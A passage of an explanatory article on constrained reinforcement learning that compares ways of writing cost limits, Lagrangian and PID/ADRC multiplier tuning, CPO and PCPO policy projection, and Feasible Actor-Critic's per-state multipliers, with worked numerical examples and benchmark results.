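# Feasible actor-critic and safety-layer methods for constrained reinforcement learning, compared with Lagrangian and recovery-based methods

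## What a safety constraint requires of a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (for a simulated car, its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps states to actions and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

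Nothing in this recipe keeps the car from hitting things. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward at every collision, but the right size of penalty is hard to find. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a small penalty may leave the policy unsafe, while a large one may keep the agent from exploring enough. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a separate signal for safety, called the cost, which is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Training must maximise reward while keeping cost within a limit. Researchers have devised many ways to enforce this limit and several ways to define it, and a policy can satisfy one definition while badly violating another.

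### Discounting, critics and the common training algorithms

An action that yields little reward now may lead to more later, so training uses sums of rewards over future steps. Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. The value of a state s under the policy, V(s), is the expected discounted sum from s. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on.

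An agent that knows its environment only through experience cannot compute these sums exactly, so a network called a critic estimates them. The critic's estimate for the present state and action should equal the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state and action, and each training step reduces the difference between the two. Actor-critic methods train the critic alongside the policy network, called the actor, and adjust the actor to favour actions with higher estimated value. A cost critic is trained the same way, with cost in place of reward, to estimate the discounted future cost of a state, or of an action in a state. Most of the methods compared in later sections depend on one.

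Safety methods often build on one of three training algorithms. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy that outputs a single action for each state, and uses the lower of two critics' value estimates to reduce overestimation. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a randomised policy and adds a bonus for randomness to keep the agent exploring. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) clips its objective to discourage large policy changes in a single update.

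PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from data the current policy has just gathered and then discards that data. TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, which store past experience in a buffer and reuse it. The difference affects safety as well as speed, because each new batch from a half-trained policy may contain collisions. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason for basing their comparison on off-policy training, which needs fewer unsafe steps.

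### Three ways to write the limit

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function and a limit on cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of turning that cost and limit into a constraint. Three forms matter most for the methods compared here. Below, c₀, c₁, c₂, … are the costs at successive steps, and E is the average over random outcomes.

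The most popular form limits the expected cost of a whole episode:

E(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d, averaged over starting states.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost of this kind. It is attractive partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so a trainer can optimise a weighted sum of the two with standard methods. It also suits budgets, such as total energy use, where only the sum matters.

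A limit on average cost is much less suitable for collisions. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that an average over starting states allows any particular state to be unsafe. Suppose the limit is 10 and the car starts with equal probability in one of two places. A policy with a future cost of 0 from the first place and 20 from the second has an average cost of 10, so it meets the limit. The constraint also doesn't show which place is dangerous.

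A second form limits the cost at each step:

E(cₜ) ≤ ε at every step t, given the state at that step.

A step constraint with limit ε = (1 − γ)d is stricter than an episode constraint with limit d. The discounted step limits add up to d, so a policy that meets the step constraint also meets the episode constraint, but the reverse does not hold. With γ = 0.99 and d = 10, for instance, the step limit is 0.1. The weakness of the step constraint is that some actions do their damage many steps later, so a policy can meet the limit at every step until it reaches a state where no action meets it.

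The third form, the statewise constraint, limits discounted future cost separately from each state:

V_c(s) ≤ d for every feasible state s,

where V_c(s) is the expected discounted cost from s onwards. Ma and colleagues impose this on every feasible starting state. Zhang and colleagues impose a version on every state and action along the way, Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ, with δ as their symbol for the limit. The word "feasible" has an exact meaning. A state is feasible under a given policy if that policy keeps its future cost within the limit. It is feasible without qualification if at least one policy does so, and the feasible region is the set of all such states. The restriction is necessary because from an infeasible state every policy breaks the limit, and a constraint that included it would have no solution.

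If every starting state is feasible, a policy that satisfies the statewise constraint with limit d also satisfies the episode constraint with the same limit, because an average of numbers that are each at most d is also at most d. The statewise constraint allows fewer policies, so the best reward under it can equal but not exceed the best reward under the episode constraint.

### Emergency braking

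A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows why some states are beyond saving. In the example that Ma and colleagues use, the state consists of the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed v, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v then takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. States with at least that much room are feasible when any collision at all breaks the limit; the rest are infeasible. (The caption of the paper's braking figure prints this inequality the wrong way round. The appendix has it right.)

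A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s cannot stop in time. Even under full braking, it covers the distance in two seconds and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the controller acts ten times a second, about twenty steps pass at zero cost before the crash, so the per-step constraint shows no violation during that time even though the crash is already unavoidable. The discounted future cost is positive from the start. If the crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the initial value is about 0.99^20, or 0.82, under full braking, which is the best the car can do.

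In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study the same task with stronger brakes (10 m/s²) and steps of 0.1 seconds. They first ran a controller that replans at each step and requires the planned distance to stay positive for a fixed number of steps. Its objective favours gentle braking, so it brakes as late as that constraint allows. With a short planning horizon, the car crashed from some states in which prompt hard braking would have stopped it. With a horizon of ten steps, or one second, the controller stayed safe from nearly all of the true feasible region.

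They then trained policies by reinforcement learning and mapped the region in which each policy stayed safe. The region was small after 10 training iterations and close to the largest possible after 10,000. A learned policy can therefore crash either because the car was in a state where no policy could have kept it safe, or because the state was feasible but the policy wasn't good enough. More training can fix the second problem, but it can help with the first only by keeping the car out of such states.

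### What a threshold guarantees

In the braking example, safety meant no collision at all. With a cost critic, this requirement becomes a limit of zero on discounted future cost. Yang and colleagues point out that, in a system without randomness, this cost is zero exactly when no violation ever occurs. But Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero may ruin reward. Zhang and colleagues set the limit on episode cost to zero for three established algorithms in a cart-pole balancing task, and all three failed to improve the policy and still incurred cost. Training usually uses a small positive limit instead, and it is not immediately obvious what that limit permits.

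Zhang and colleagues use δ = 0.1 with γ = 0.99 and binary cost. A violation k steps ahead adds its probability times 0.99^k to the discounted future cost, so its probability can be at most 0.1/0.99^k:

| Steps ahead | Highest probability of a violation that the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.75 |
| 229 | about 1 |

The same figures also bound the chance of at least one violation by step k. Beyond 229 steps, the limit does not rule out even a certain crash.

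Zhang and colleagues describe δ = 0.1 as equivalent to a safe planning span of at least 100 steps. For a system without randomness, this is correct and even conservative, since any violation within 229 steps would push the discounted cost above 0.1. With randomness, a policy can meet the limit and still have a 27% chance of a violation within 100 steps. A span of 100 steps is longer than many control tasks need. In their example, a racing car needs 20 steps to slow down for an obstacle, so looking further ahead changes nothing.

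A policy that persistently violates safety at a low rate can also satisfy the constraint. If a fraction r of steps is unsafe, evenly spread, the discounted future cost is r/(1 − γ), or 100r at γ = 0.99. The limit of 0.1 used by Zhang and colleagues therefore permits one unsafe step in a thousand. If such steps occur independently, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one. Ma and colleagues use the same conversion in reverse, starting from a tolerated rate of 10% unsafe steps to get a limit of 10, which is a hundred times looser. Policies reported to satisfy a statewise constraint in different papers can therefore have very different levels of safety.

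Loosening δ from 0.1 to 1 raises the permitted steady rate to 1% of steps, and Zhang and colleagues say the resulting constraint limits only the present step. In their cart-pole experiment, this change had little effect on the learning curves, but the final policy no longer reached zero cost.

None of these limits directly restricts the probability of a collision, which is often what an engineer wants to limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent. A policy averages one unsafe step per episode if it touches an obstacle for one step in every episode, or if it avoids contact in 99 episodes out of 100 and spends 100 steps in contact with an obstacle in the other.

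Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode also limits the probability of having any, because, as Wachi and colleagues explain, that probability can never exceed the expected number. Holding the undiscounted expected count to 0.1 therefore caps the probability at 10%. This test is conservative. A policy that is clean in 99 episodes out of 100 but averages 100 unsafe steps in the remaining episodes has only a 1% chance of a violation per episode, yet it fails because its expected count is 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes a related method that replaces the probability limit with a limit on cumulative cost, tightened by a margin chosen so that the required probability of safe operation holds up to a set time.

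### Safe when, and on what evidence

A constraint can apply only to the finished policy, or to every step the agent takes while learning. Zhang and colleagues state that they aim at the finished policy and do not try to rule out violations during training. For each method they report the episode cost rate, which is the share of steps in a test episode that incur cost, and the total cost rate, which is the share of all training steps that do. The two can differ widely. On their cart-pole task, a method with a separate recovery policy finished with an episode cost rate of 0.10% after incurring cost in 16.63% of its training steps. Those steps use only computing time in a simulator, but each could break something on a physical robot.

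*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead treats problems in which the constraint must hold with probability one even during training, motivated by planetary exploration and healthcare. Meeting this requirement takes prior knowledge, because an agent without it cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, methods that allow no violations during training rely on a known model of the system's dynamics or a carefully hand-designed safety function.

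Mestres and colleagues say that common constrained algorithms generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Their own method gives a weaker guarantee that limits how far the policy can violate the constraint during training. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the violation stays below a margin made up of the bias in the estimates plus an error that shrinks as the agent runs more episodes per update. The probability that this bound fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. The number of episodes the proof requires grows at least in proportion to the number of policy parameters, which is a heavy requirement for a neural network. They ran the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that those experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

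Most methods provide only an estimate of the trained policy's cost, not a proof that it satisfies the constraint. The true discounted cost is unknown during training, so the constraint is applied to the output of a cost critic trained on a finite sample of situations. With a limit of 0.1, an error of 0.1 is as large as the entire allowance. Collisions make the problem worse because they become rare as the policy improves, leaving few fresh examples to train the critic on. Learned maps of the feasible region have the same weakness, including those based on reachability, which evaluate a state by the worst moment of its future instead of by a discounted sum. Yang and colleagues note that neural versions often lack formal guarantees and that attempts to verify them are limited by scale.

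Besides a constraint and an estimate of cost, a method needs a way to enforce the constraint. Zhang and colleagues sort the methods that learn without a model of the environment into three families, and some later methods combine two of them.

| Family | What it changes | How it works | Weakness that Zhang and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The training objective | Adds weighted cost to the objective, with one weight for the whole policy or a separate weight for each state | A penalty in training does not reliably enforce a hard limit in use |
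| Correction | The action | Replaces an action predicted to be unsafe with a nearby one predicted to be safe | The corrected action may be safe but far from the best one |
| Recovery | The policy in charge | Hands control to a second, risk-reducing policy when the task policy's action looks dangerous | The second policy tends to be too cautious, and the two can conflict and leave the agent stuck |

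## Lagrangian methods and policy projection

The simplest way to enforce a limit on average cost is to penalize the policy for cost and adjust the penalty weight until the limit holds. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the Lagrangian methods in this section use one multiplier for the whole policy. A second group of methods, which began with Constrained Policy Optimization, restricts each policy update directly.

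### The Lagrangian of a CMDP

Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π, averaged over starting states, let J_c(π) be its expected discounted cost, and let d be the limit. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If a policy stays within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). So the policy with the highest worst-case L solves the constrained problem.

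Training works in the opposite order, looking first for the best policy at a given λ, then for the λ at which that best value is lowest. This is the dual problem, and in general its value can exceed the best constrained reward. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) credits Paternain et al. (2019) with proving that the difference is zero for constrained reinforcement learning. Such results usually assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy with a cost strictly below the limit.

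The dual is attractive because fixing λ turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step. But the right λ may not determine the right policy. Suppose a robot has a short route with reward 10 and cost 20, a long route with reward 4 and cost 0, and a limit of 10 on average cost. Its best policy is to take each route half the time, for an average reward of 7. The short route has the higher penalised value when λ is below 0.3, and the long route does when λ is above 0.3. At 0.3, every mixture of the two has the same penalised value, including those that exceed the limit.

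### One round of training

PPO-Lagrangian, the usual on-policy version, begins each round by running the current policy for a batch of episodes and averaging their cost. It then computes one advantage for reward and one for cost, where an action's advantage is the amount by which its value exceeds the average value of the policy's actions in that state. To update the policy, it puts the combination A_r − λA_c into PPO's clipped objective. Some implementations also divide this combination by 1 + λ, which, as *CSPO* (2026) explains, keeps the direction of the update but stops a large multiplier from inflating its size.

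The last step, dual ascent, moves the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)),

where Ĵ_c is the measured average cost and η is the multiplier's learning rate. The documentation of the OmniSafe software library, in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, warns that the result is sensitive to both η and the initial λ. If either is too large the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small it may violate the constraint.

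The off-policy version takes its data from a replay buffer D. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software toolkit for safe driving, write the two updates as

θ ← θ − η_θ ∇_θ E_D[−Q(s, π_θ(s)) + λQ_c(s, π_θ(s))]

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ E_D[Q_c(s, π_θ(s)) − d]),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and Q and Q_c are the reward and cost critics. PPO-Lagrangian can measure the violation from fresh episodes, but here the violation is a critic's estimate, so an error in the cost critic distorts both the policy update and the multiplier. The average also runs over states in the buffer, not over starting states, so the constraint is not quite the one in the CMDP.

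SAC-Lagrangian, the off-policy version, needs far less data than PPO-Lagrangian. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that SAC-Lagrangian has biased value estimates, while PPO-Lagrangian has more stable updates but needs more experience. Spoor and colleagues trained each of their PPO policies for 35 million steps.

SafeRL-Kit sets the learning rate to 0.0003 for the policy and 0.00001 for the multiplier λ, because the theory requires the policy to adapt faster. If the cost estimate stays 1 above the limit, λ takes 100,000 updates to rise from 0 to 1.

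### Why the multiplier lags

To see what goes wrong in a small model, suppose the cost limit is 25 and a policy fully trained at multiplier λ has a cost of 50 − 25λ, so the right multiplier is 1. Training starts from a policy that ignores cost. Each round moves the policy's cost a fifth of the way to 50 − 25λ, then raises λ by 0.015 times the violation measured at the start of the round.

| Round | Cost (limit 25) | Multiplier (right value 1) |
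|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 44.8 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 20.9 | 1.86 |
| 12 | 13.2 | 1.36 |
| 14 | 15.1 | 1.01 |
| 19 | 26.2 | 0.60 |
| 23 | 30.5 | 0.80 |

The multiplier λ passes its correct value by round 3, but the policy has barely changed by then, so the violation persists and λ keeps rising. It peaks in round 8, just as the cost drops below the limit. The penalty is now nearly twice what it should be, and the policy becomes much more cautious than the limit requires. λ then falls for as long as the cost stays below the limit. It ends up too low, and the violations return.

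A smaller learning rate reduces the swings but prolongs the first violation. At a rate of 0.005, the cost never falls below 22, but it stays above the limit for the first 17 rounds, compared with the first 8 at 0.015.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, where the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Dual ascent adds up past violations, which makes it a form of integral control. A quarter-cycle lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

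Better cost estimates would not remove the problem. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that, for a fixed policy with cost c and cost limit d, the dual objective λ(d − c) is linear in λ. Its minimum is at λ = 0 when c is below d and at the largest allowed λ when c is above d. Even if c is known perfectly, the minimizing λ therefore jumps from one extreme to the other as c crosses d. Small gradient steps soften the jump, but λ can still oscillate as the policy changes in response.

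Their remedy adds two terms. A quadratic term in λ makes the response continuous, and a term based on the cost of the most rewarding trajectories can switch on the penalty before the average cost reaches the limit. They prove that the method reaches the constrained optimum only if one of its settings matches a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance.

### PID control of the multiplier

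Stooke and colleagues replaced dual ascent with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The proportional term reacts at once and fades as soon as the violation does. Adding it to the small model, with K_P = 0.04 and everything else unchanged, brings the cost under the limit in round 7. After that, the cost never falls below 22.6 or rises more than 0.2 above the limit. The derivative term increases the penalty while cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the limit.

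The mathematical argument treats training as a continuous process. Under dual ascent, the policy parameters x obey the equation of a forced oscillator,

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0,

where g is the constraint violation, α is the multiplier's learning rate and A is a matrix that acts as friction. A proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A. This addition can never be negative friction, so it can only help the oscillation die out. The derivative term has no such clean effect, and Stooke and colleagues concede that it may cause instability.

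They report better cost control than plain dual ascent and a new best result on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks. However, *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between PID and plain dual ascent when using TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the predecessor of PPO, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID version of PPO-Lagrangian with several constraints and found that the multiplier's behaviour still depended on the three PID coefficients, whereas plain dual ascent has only one rate to tune.

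### ADRC: a moving target and an observer

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control. At the start of training the policy is usually far over the limit, and enforcing the limit immediately causes large swings in λ. The controller therefore tracks a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. It also uses an observer to keep a running estimate of everything other than the multiplier that affects cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and offsets this estimated disturbance.

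The full ADRC update has proportional, integral and derivative terms, all measured from the moving target, plus a correction for the target's acceleration. With a constant target, it is a PID rule whose three gains depend on one another. The practical benefit is that a formula sets a lower bound for the observer's speed, which the method estimates during training. The paper also proves that ADRC estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control at every frequency, but the proof compares it with plain dual ascent, not PID.

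The table gives the percentage of training during which each method broke the limit on each of two tasks. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the predecessor of TD3.

| Base algorithm | CarPush: plain | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
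| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC violates the limit for the smallest share of training in every row, though for the two off-policy algorithms on RacecarGoal its share is less than four points below PID's. Even the lowest share in the table is 29%. PID does better than plain dual ascent in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a modest amount.

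These figures are noisy. Plain TRPO-Lagrangian broke the limit on RacecarGoal 64% of the time in this comparison and 87% in a separate test in the same paper. That gap is wider than most of the improvements in the table. The method also remains sensitive to its settings. With PPO on RacecarGoal, raising one control gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%, though every value tried stayed below PID's 79%. Removing the moving target raised the rate from 33% to 65%, while removing the observer's gain raised it to 54%.

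### How much the choice of multiplier matters

Spoor and colleagues asked what any multiplier can achieve. They trained PPO on each of eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and ten random seeds per multiplier. In four of the tasks a point robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a simulated walker or runner must keep under a speed limit.

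The multiplier that matched a given cost limit differed widely between tasks, as did the amount of reward lost by tightening the limit. In the Circle task, tightening the limit below a cost of about 20 lost a lot of reward, while loosening it above 20 gained little. In the Button task, reward changed with the limit at a roughly constant rate. Results also varied so much between seeds that a method with an acceptable average cost could still produce individual policies that broke the limit.

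They then compared three ways of setting the multiplier, each at two cost limits per task: the best fixed value from the sweep, dual ascent, and a PID controller. Dual ascent kept average cost within the limit in 12 of 16 cases, and the other two methods each did so in 9. When dual ascent exceeded the limit, it did so by a small amount, at most a cost of 27.8 against a limit of 25. The PID controller exceeded the limit by much more in the Goal task, with a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. No method was best in every case, and the ranking changed with the cost limit even within a single task.

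This is weak evidence against PID control in general. The study tested only one setting, with the derivative term switched off, and acknowledges this limitation. The PID controller's coefficient on accumulated violation was 0.0001, compared with a learning rate of 0.035 for dual ascent, so it responded much more slowly. Together with the Saute RL and ADRC results, this suggests that PID can damp oscillations when tuned well for the task, but that users shouldn't expect an improvement from the default settings.

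The fixed multipliers did surprisingly badly, given that in theory the optimal λ makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. In the Circle task, the chosen value gave a cost of only 4.8 against a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to smoothing in their estimated curves. Another possible cause is that, as in the example of the robot with two routes, a tiny change near the right multiplier can switch the policy to very different behaviour.

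### CPO and PCPO: restricting the policy update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, builds the limit into each update. Starting from the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π with the largest estimated gain in reward that meets two conditions:

J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, and the distance between π and π_k is at most δ.

Here A_c is the cost advantage under the current policy, and the distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The first condition uses data gathered by the old policy to predict the new policy's cost. If the current cost is 24, the limit is 25 and γ = 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage per step can be at most 0.01. The second condition keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for this prediction to be reliable.

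*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) restates CPO's bound on how far the prediction can be wrong. The new policy's true cost can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,400 times ε. An ε of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140, so the guarantee of near-satisfaction at every update can be too loose to be of much use in practice. CPO also takes a lot of computation, because it approximates the problem using the inverse of a large matrix and then repeatedly shortens the step until the result is acceptable.

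Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) updates the policy in two steps. The first improves reward within the allowed distance from the current policy, ignoring cost. The second moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. For example, suppose the first step leaves predicted cost at 28 against a limit of 25, and cost changes by 6 per unit of movement in its steepest direction. If distance between parameters is Euclidean, the projection then moves them half a unit in the direction that lowers cost fastest.

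PCPO projects a policy, meaning the full set of network parameters, once per training update. The finished policy acts with no further correction. A safety layer instead adjusts each action as the agent acts. The two are easily confused. Hazra and colleagues introduce projection methods as moving unsafe actions into a feasible region, but later correctly describe PCPO as projecting policies. The difference matters for safety because a policy projected to meet an average cost limit can still choose a dangerous action in a particular state.

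Experiments have not shown a clear advantage for this approach over a Lagrange multiplier. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering several robot types, ranks Lagrangian methods safest overall. It found that CPO-based methods kept reward close to that of unconstrained training but compromised safety, especially in high-dimensional tasks. There were exceptions, and on robot arms the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward.

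### The IP3O benchmark

Hazra and colleagues provide a more recent comparison that includes their own method, IP3O (Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization). IP3O uses a fixed penalty factor of 20 instead of a multiplier. When predicted cost is over the limit, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. When predicted cost is under the limit, the policy receives a small bonus that levels off as the cost falls further, so the incentive to be safe begins before the limit is reached. They acknowledge in the appendix that the bonus can reduce reward somewhat, since it keeps pushing the policy towards lower cost after the constraint is met.

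They compared it with eight constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, CPO and PCPO, on speed-limited robots, Safety Gymnasium navigation and driving-like tasks. The cost limit was 25 throughout. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit applies to the undiscounted total, a 1,000-step episode can have up to 25 unsafe steps, or 2.5%.

The paper presents its main results as learning curves, not tables of scores. PCPO earned more reward than IP3O on two of the four speed-limited robots, the Ant and the HalfCheetah, but struggled to find a policy within the limit. On the navigation tasks, PCPO again earned more reward but did not stay within the limit. IP3O had the lowest overall violations on the speed-limited and driving-like tasks. It was slightly worse than the best method on navigation, where its policies frequently broke the limit.

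The comparison supports the view that policy projection does not reliably enforce even an average limit. It is less convincing as a ranking, because Hazra and colleagues set the size of IP3O's safety bonus separately for each group of tasks (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0), and their own tests show that this setting strongly affects compliance. Training was also short, at 2.5 million steps (500 rounds of 5,000), a fourteenth of what Spoor and colleagues used. This could disadvantage methods whose multiplier adapts slowly.

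### What an average-cost method can promise

In theory, dual ascent converges to the best policy that meets the limit on average cost. The proofs require a zero duality gap and a multiplier that changes much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that a slow multiplier works against safety during training, since the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. In practice, the policy is a neural network that each round only partly optimises, and the cost is an estimate. Yu and colleagues prove convergence for their smoother multiplier only when the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state, and test the neural version by experiment.

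Even a method that kept the average exactly at the limit would leave individual episodes uncontrolled. The Saute RL comparison recorded how cost was distributed across episodes during training, in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal:

| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded by 10% of episodes | Exceeded by 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
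| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |

Compared with unconstrained training, PID control cut the mean episode cost by almost a third but raised the 99th percentile. The objective allows this because it gives equal weight to equal cost reductions in mild and severe episodes.

The same applies to states. In the earlier example of a car with one safe and one dangerous starting place, the average cost equals the limit, so dual ascent leaves λ unchanged. If each state had its own multiplier, the violation at the dangerous place would keep raising the penalty there.

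## Feasible Actor-Critic: a separate penalty for each state

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) uses a neural network to give each state s its own Lagrange multiplier, λ(s), so the penalty can be heavy in front of an obstacle and zero on an open road. Ma and colleagues published it in May 2021 and describe it as the first constrained method to enforce safety from each starting state without a model of the environment. They interpret a very large multiplier as a sign that no policy could keep the agent safe from that state.

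### From one constraint to infinitely many

FAC addresses the statewise problem:

maximise J(π) subject to V_c(s) ≤ d for every feasible starting state s.

The objective is still reward averaged over starting states, and only the constraint differs from the average-cost problem. With one multiplier for each constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λ(s)(V_c(s) − d), with λ(s) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the feasible starting states. No trainer can compute this sum. In a continuous state space it has infinitely many terms, and nobody knows in advance which states are feasible. Ma and colleagues replace it with an average over starting states drawn at random:

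L(π, λ) = E[V(s) − λ(s)(V_c(s) − d)].

The average can replace the sum because multiplying a constraint by a positive number does not change which policies satisfy it. In the average, the violation at s has weight p(s)λ(s), where p(s) is the probability of starting there. If the sum needs a weight of 0.5 on a state with p(s) = 0.1, setting λ(s) = 5 gives the same weight in the average. States with p(s) = 0 drop out, but the original problem does not constrain them either. Since λ(s) can take any non-negative value, the average can reproduce every weighting that the sum allows, and a batch of sampled states is enough to estimate the average. The paper gives this result as Theorem 7.

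The theorem assumes that an optimal λ exists. None exists if the agent sometimes starts in a state from which every policy breaks the limit, because raising λ(s) there always lowers the Lagrangian further. The proof excludes such states. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that shares three authors with FAC but measures safety differently, handles them explicitly. It caps the multiplier at a large value, and its objective in infeasible states is only to minimise the violation, regardless of reward. As the cap rises, the solution of the sampled problem approaches that of the problem written with the true feasible region, provided each problem has a unique solution.

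FAC's algorithm also differs from its theorem in which states it constrains. It samples states from the replay buffer, which holds states from the middle of episodes as well as starting states, and applies the limit to all of them. This is stricter than the original problem, which limits cost only from starting states. Suppose a robot's only danger is a rough patch 50 steps ahead, and its discounted future cost at the start is 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, that cost rises to 9 / 0.99^50 ≈ 14.9 by the time the robot reaches the patch. If the limit is 10, the starting state meets the constraint but the later state violates it.

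Ma and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that there is no duality gap. Paternain et al. (2019) proved this for limits on average cost. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), extending that kind of argument to a separate constraint for every state is a significant challenge. The paper's convergence proof assumes the necessary convexity.

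### One round of training

FAC builds on SAC. It trains two reward critics, a cost critic, a policy network and a multiplier network, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. In each round the agent acts with its current policy and stores every state, action, reward, cost and next state in the buffer. Each gradient step then draws a batch of 256 stored transitions.

The cost critic minimises the squared error

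½[Q_c(s, a) − (c + γQ̄_c(s′, a′))]²,

where s′ is the next state, a′ is an action the current policy would take there, and Q̄_c is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target steady. The reward critics learn in the same way, with SAC's bonus for randomness included.

The policy minimises

E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s)(Q_c(s, a) − d)].

The first term is SAC's randomness bonus with weight α, and the rest is reward minus the state's own penalty. The limit d does not depend on the action, so it does not appear in the policy's gradient and influences the policy only through λ(s).

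The multiplier network maximises

E[λ(s)(Q_c(s, a) − d)].

Its update raises λ(s) where the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it where the cost is below.

For example, a state might have two possible actions under a cost limit of 10. The quick action has a reward value of 20 and a cost value of 14, while the careful action has a reward value of 17 and a cost value of 9. At λ(s) = 0.5 the penalised values are 13 and 12.5, so the policy favours the quick action. Its cost value is 4 over the limit, so the next multiplier update raises λ(s), and once λ(s) passes 0.6 the policy favours the careful action. If the same batch contains a state with a cost value of 3, which is 7 under the limit, FAC lowers the multiplier there while raising it at the first state. A single multiplier would be updated using the average of +4 and −7, so it would fall, and the policy would keep choosing the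 quick action.

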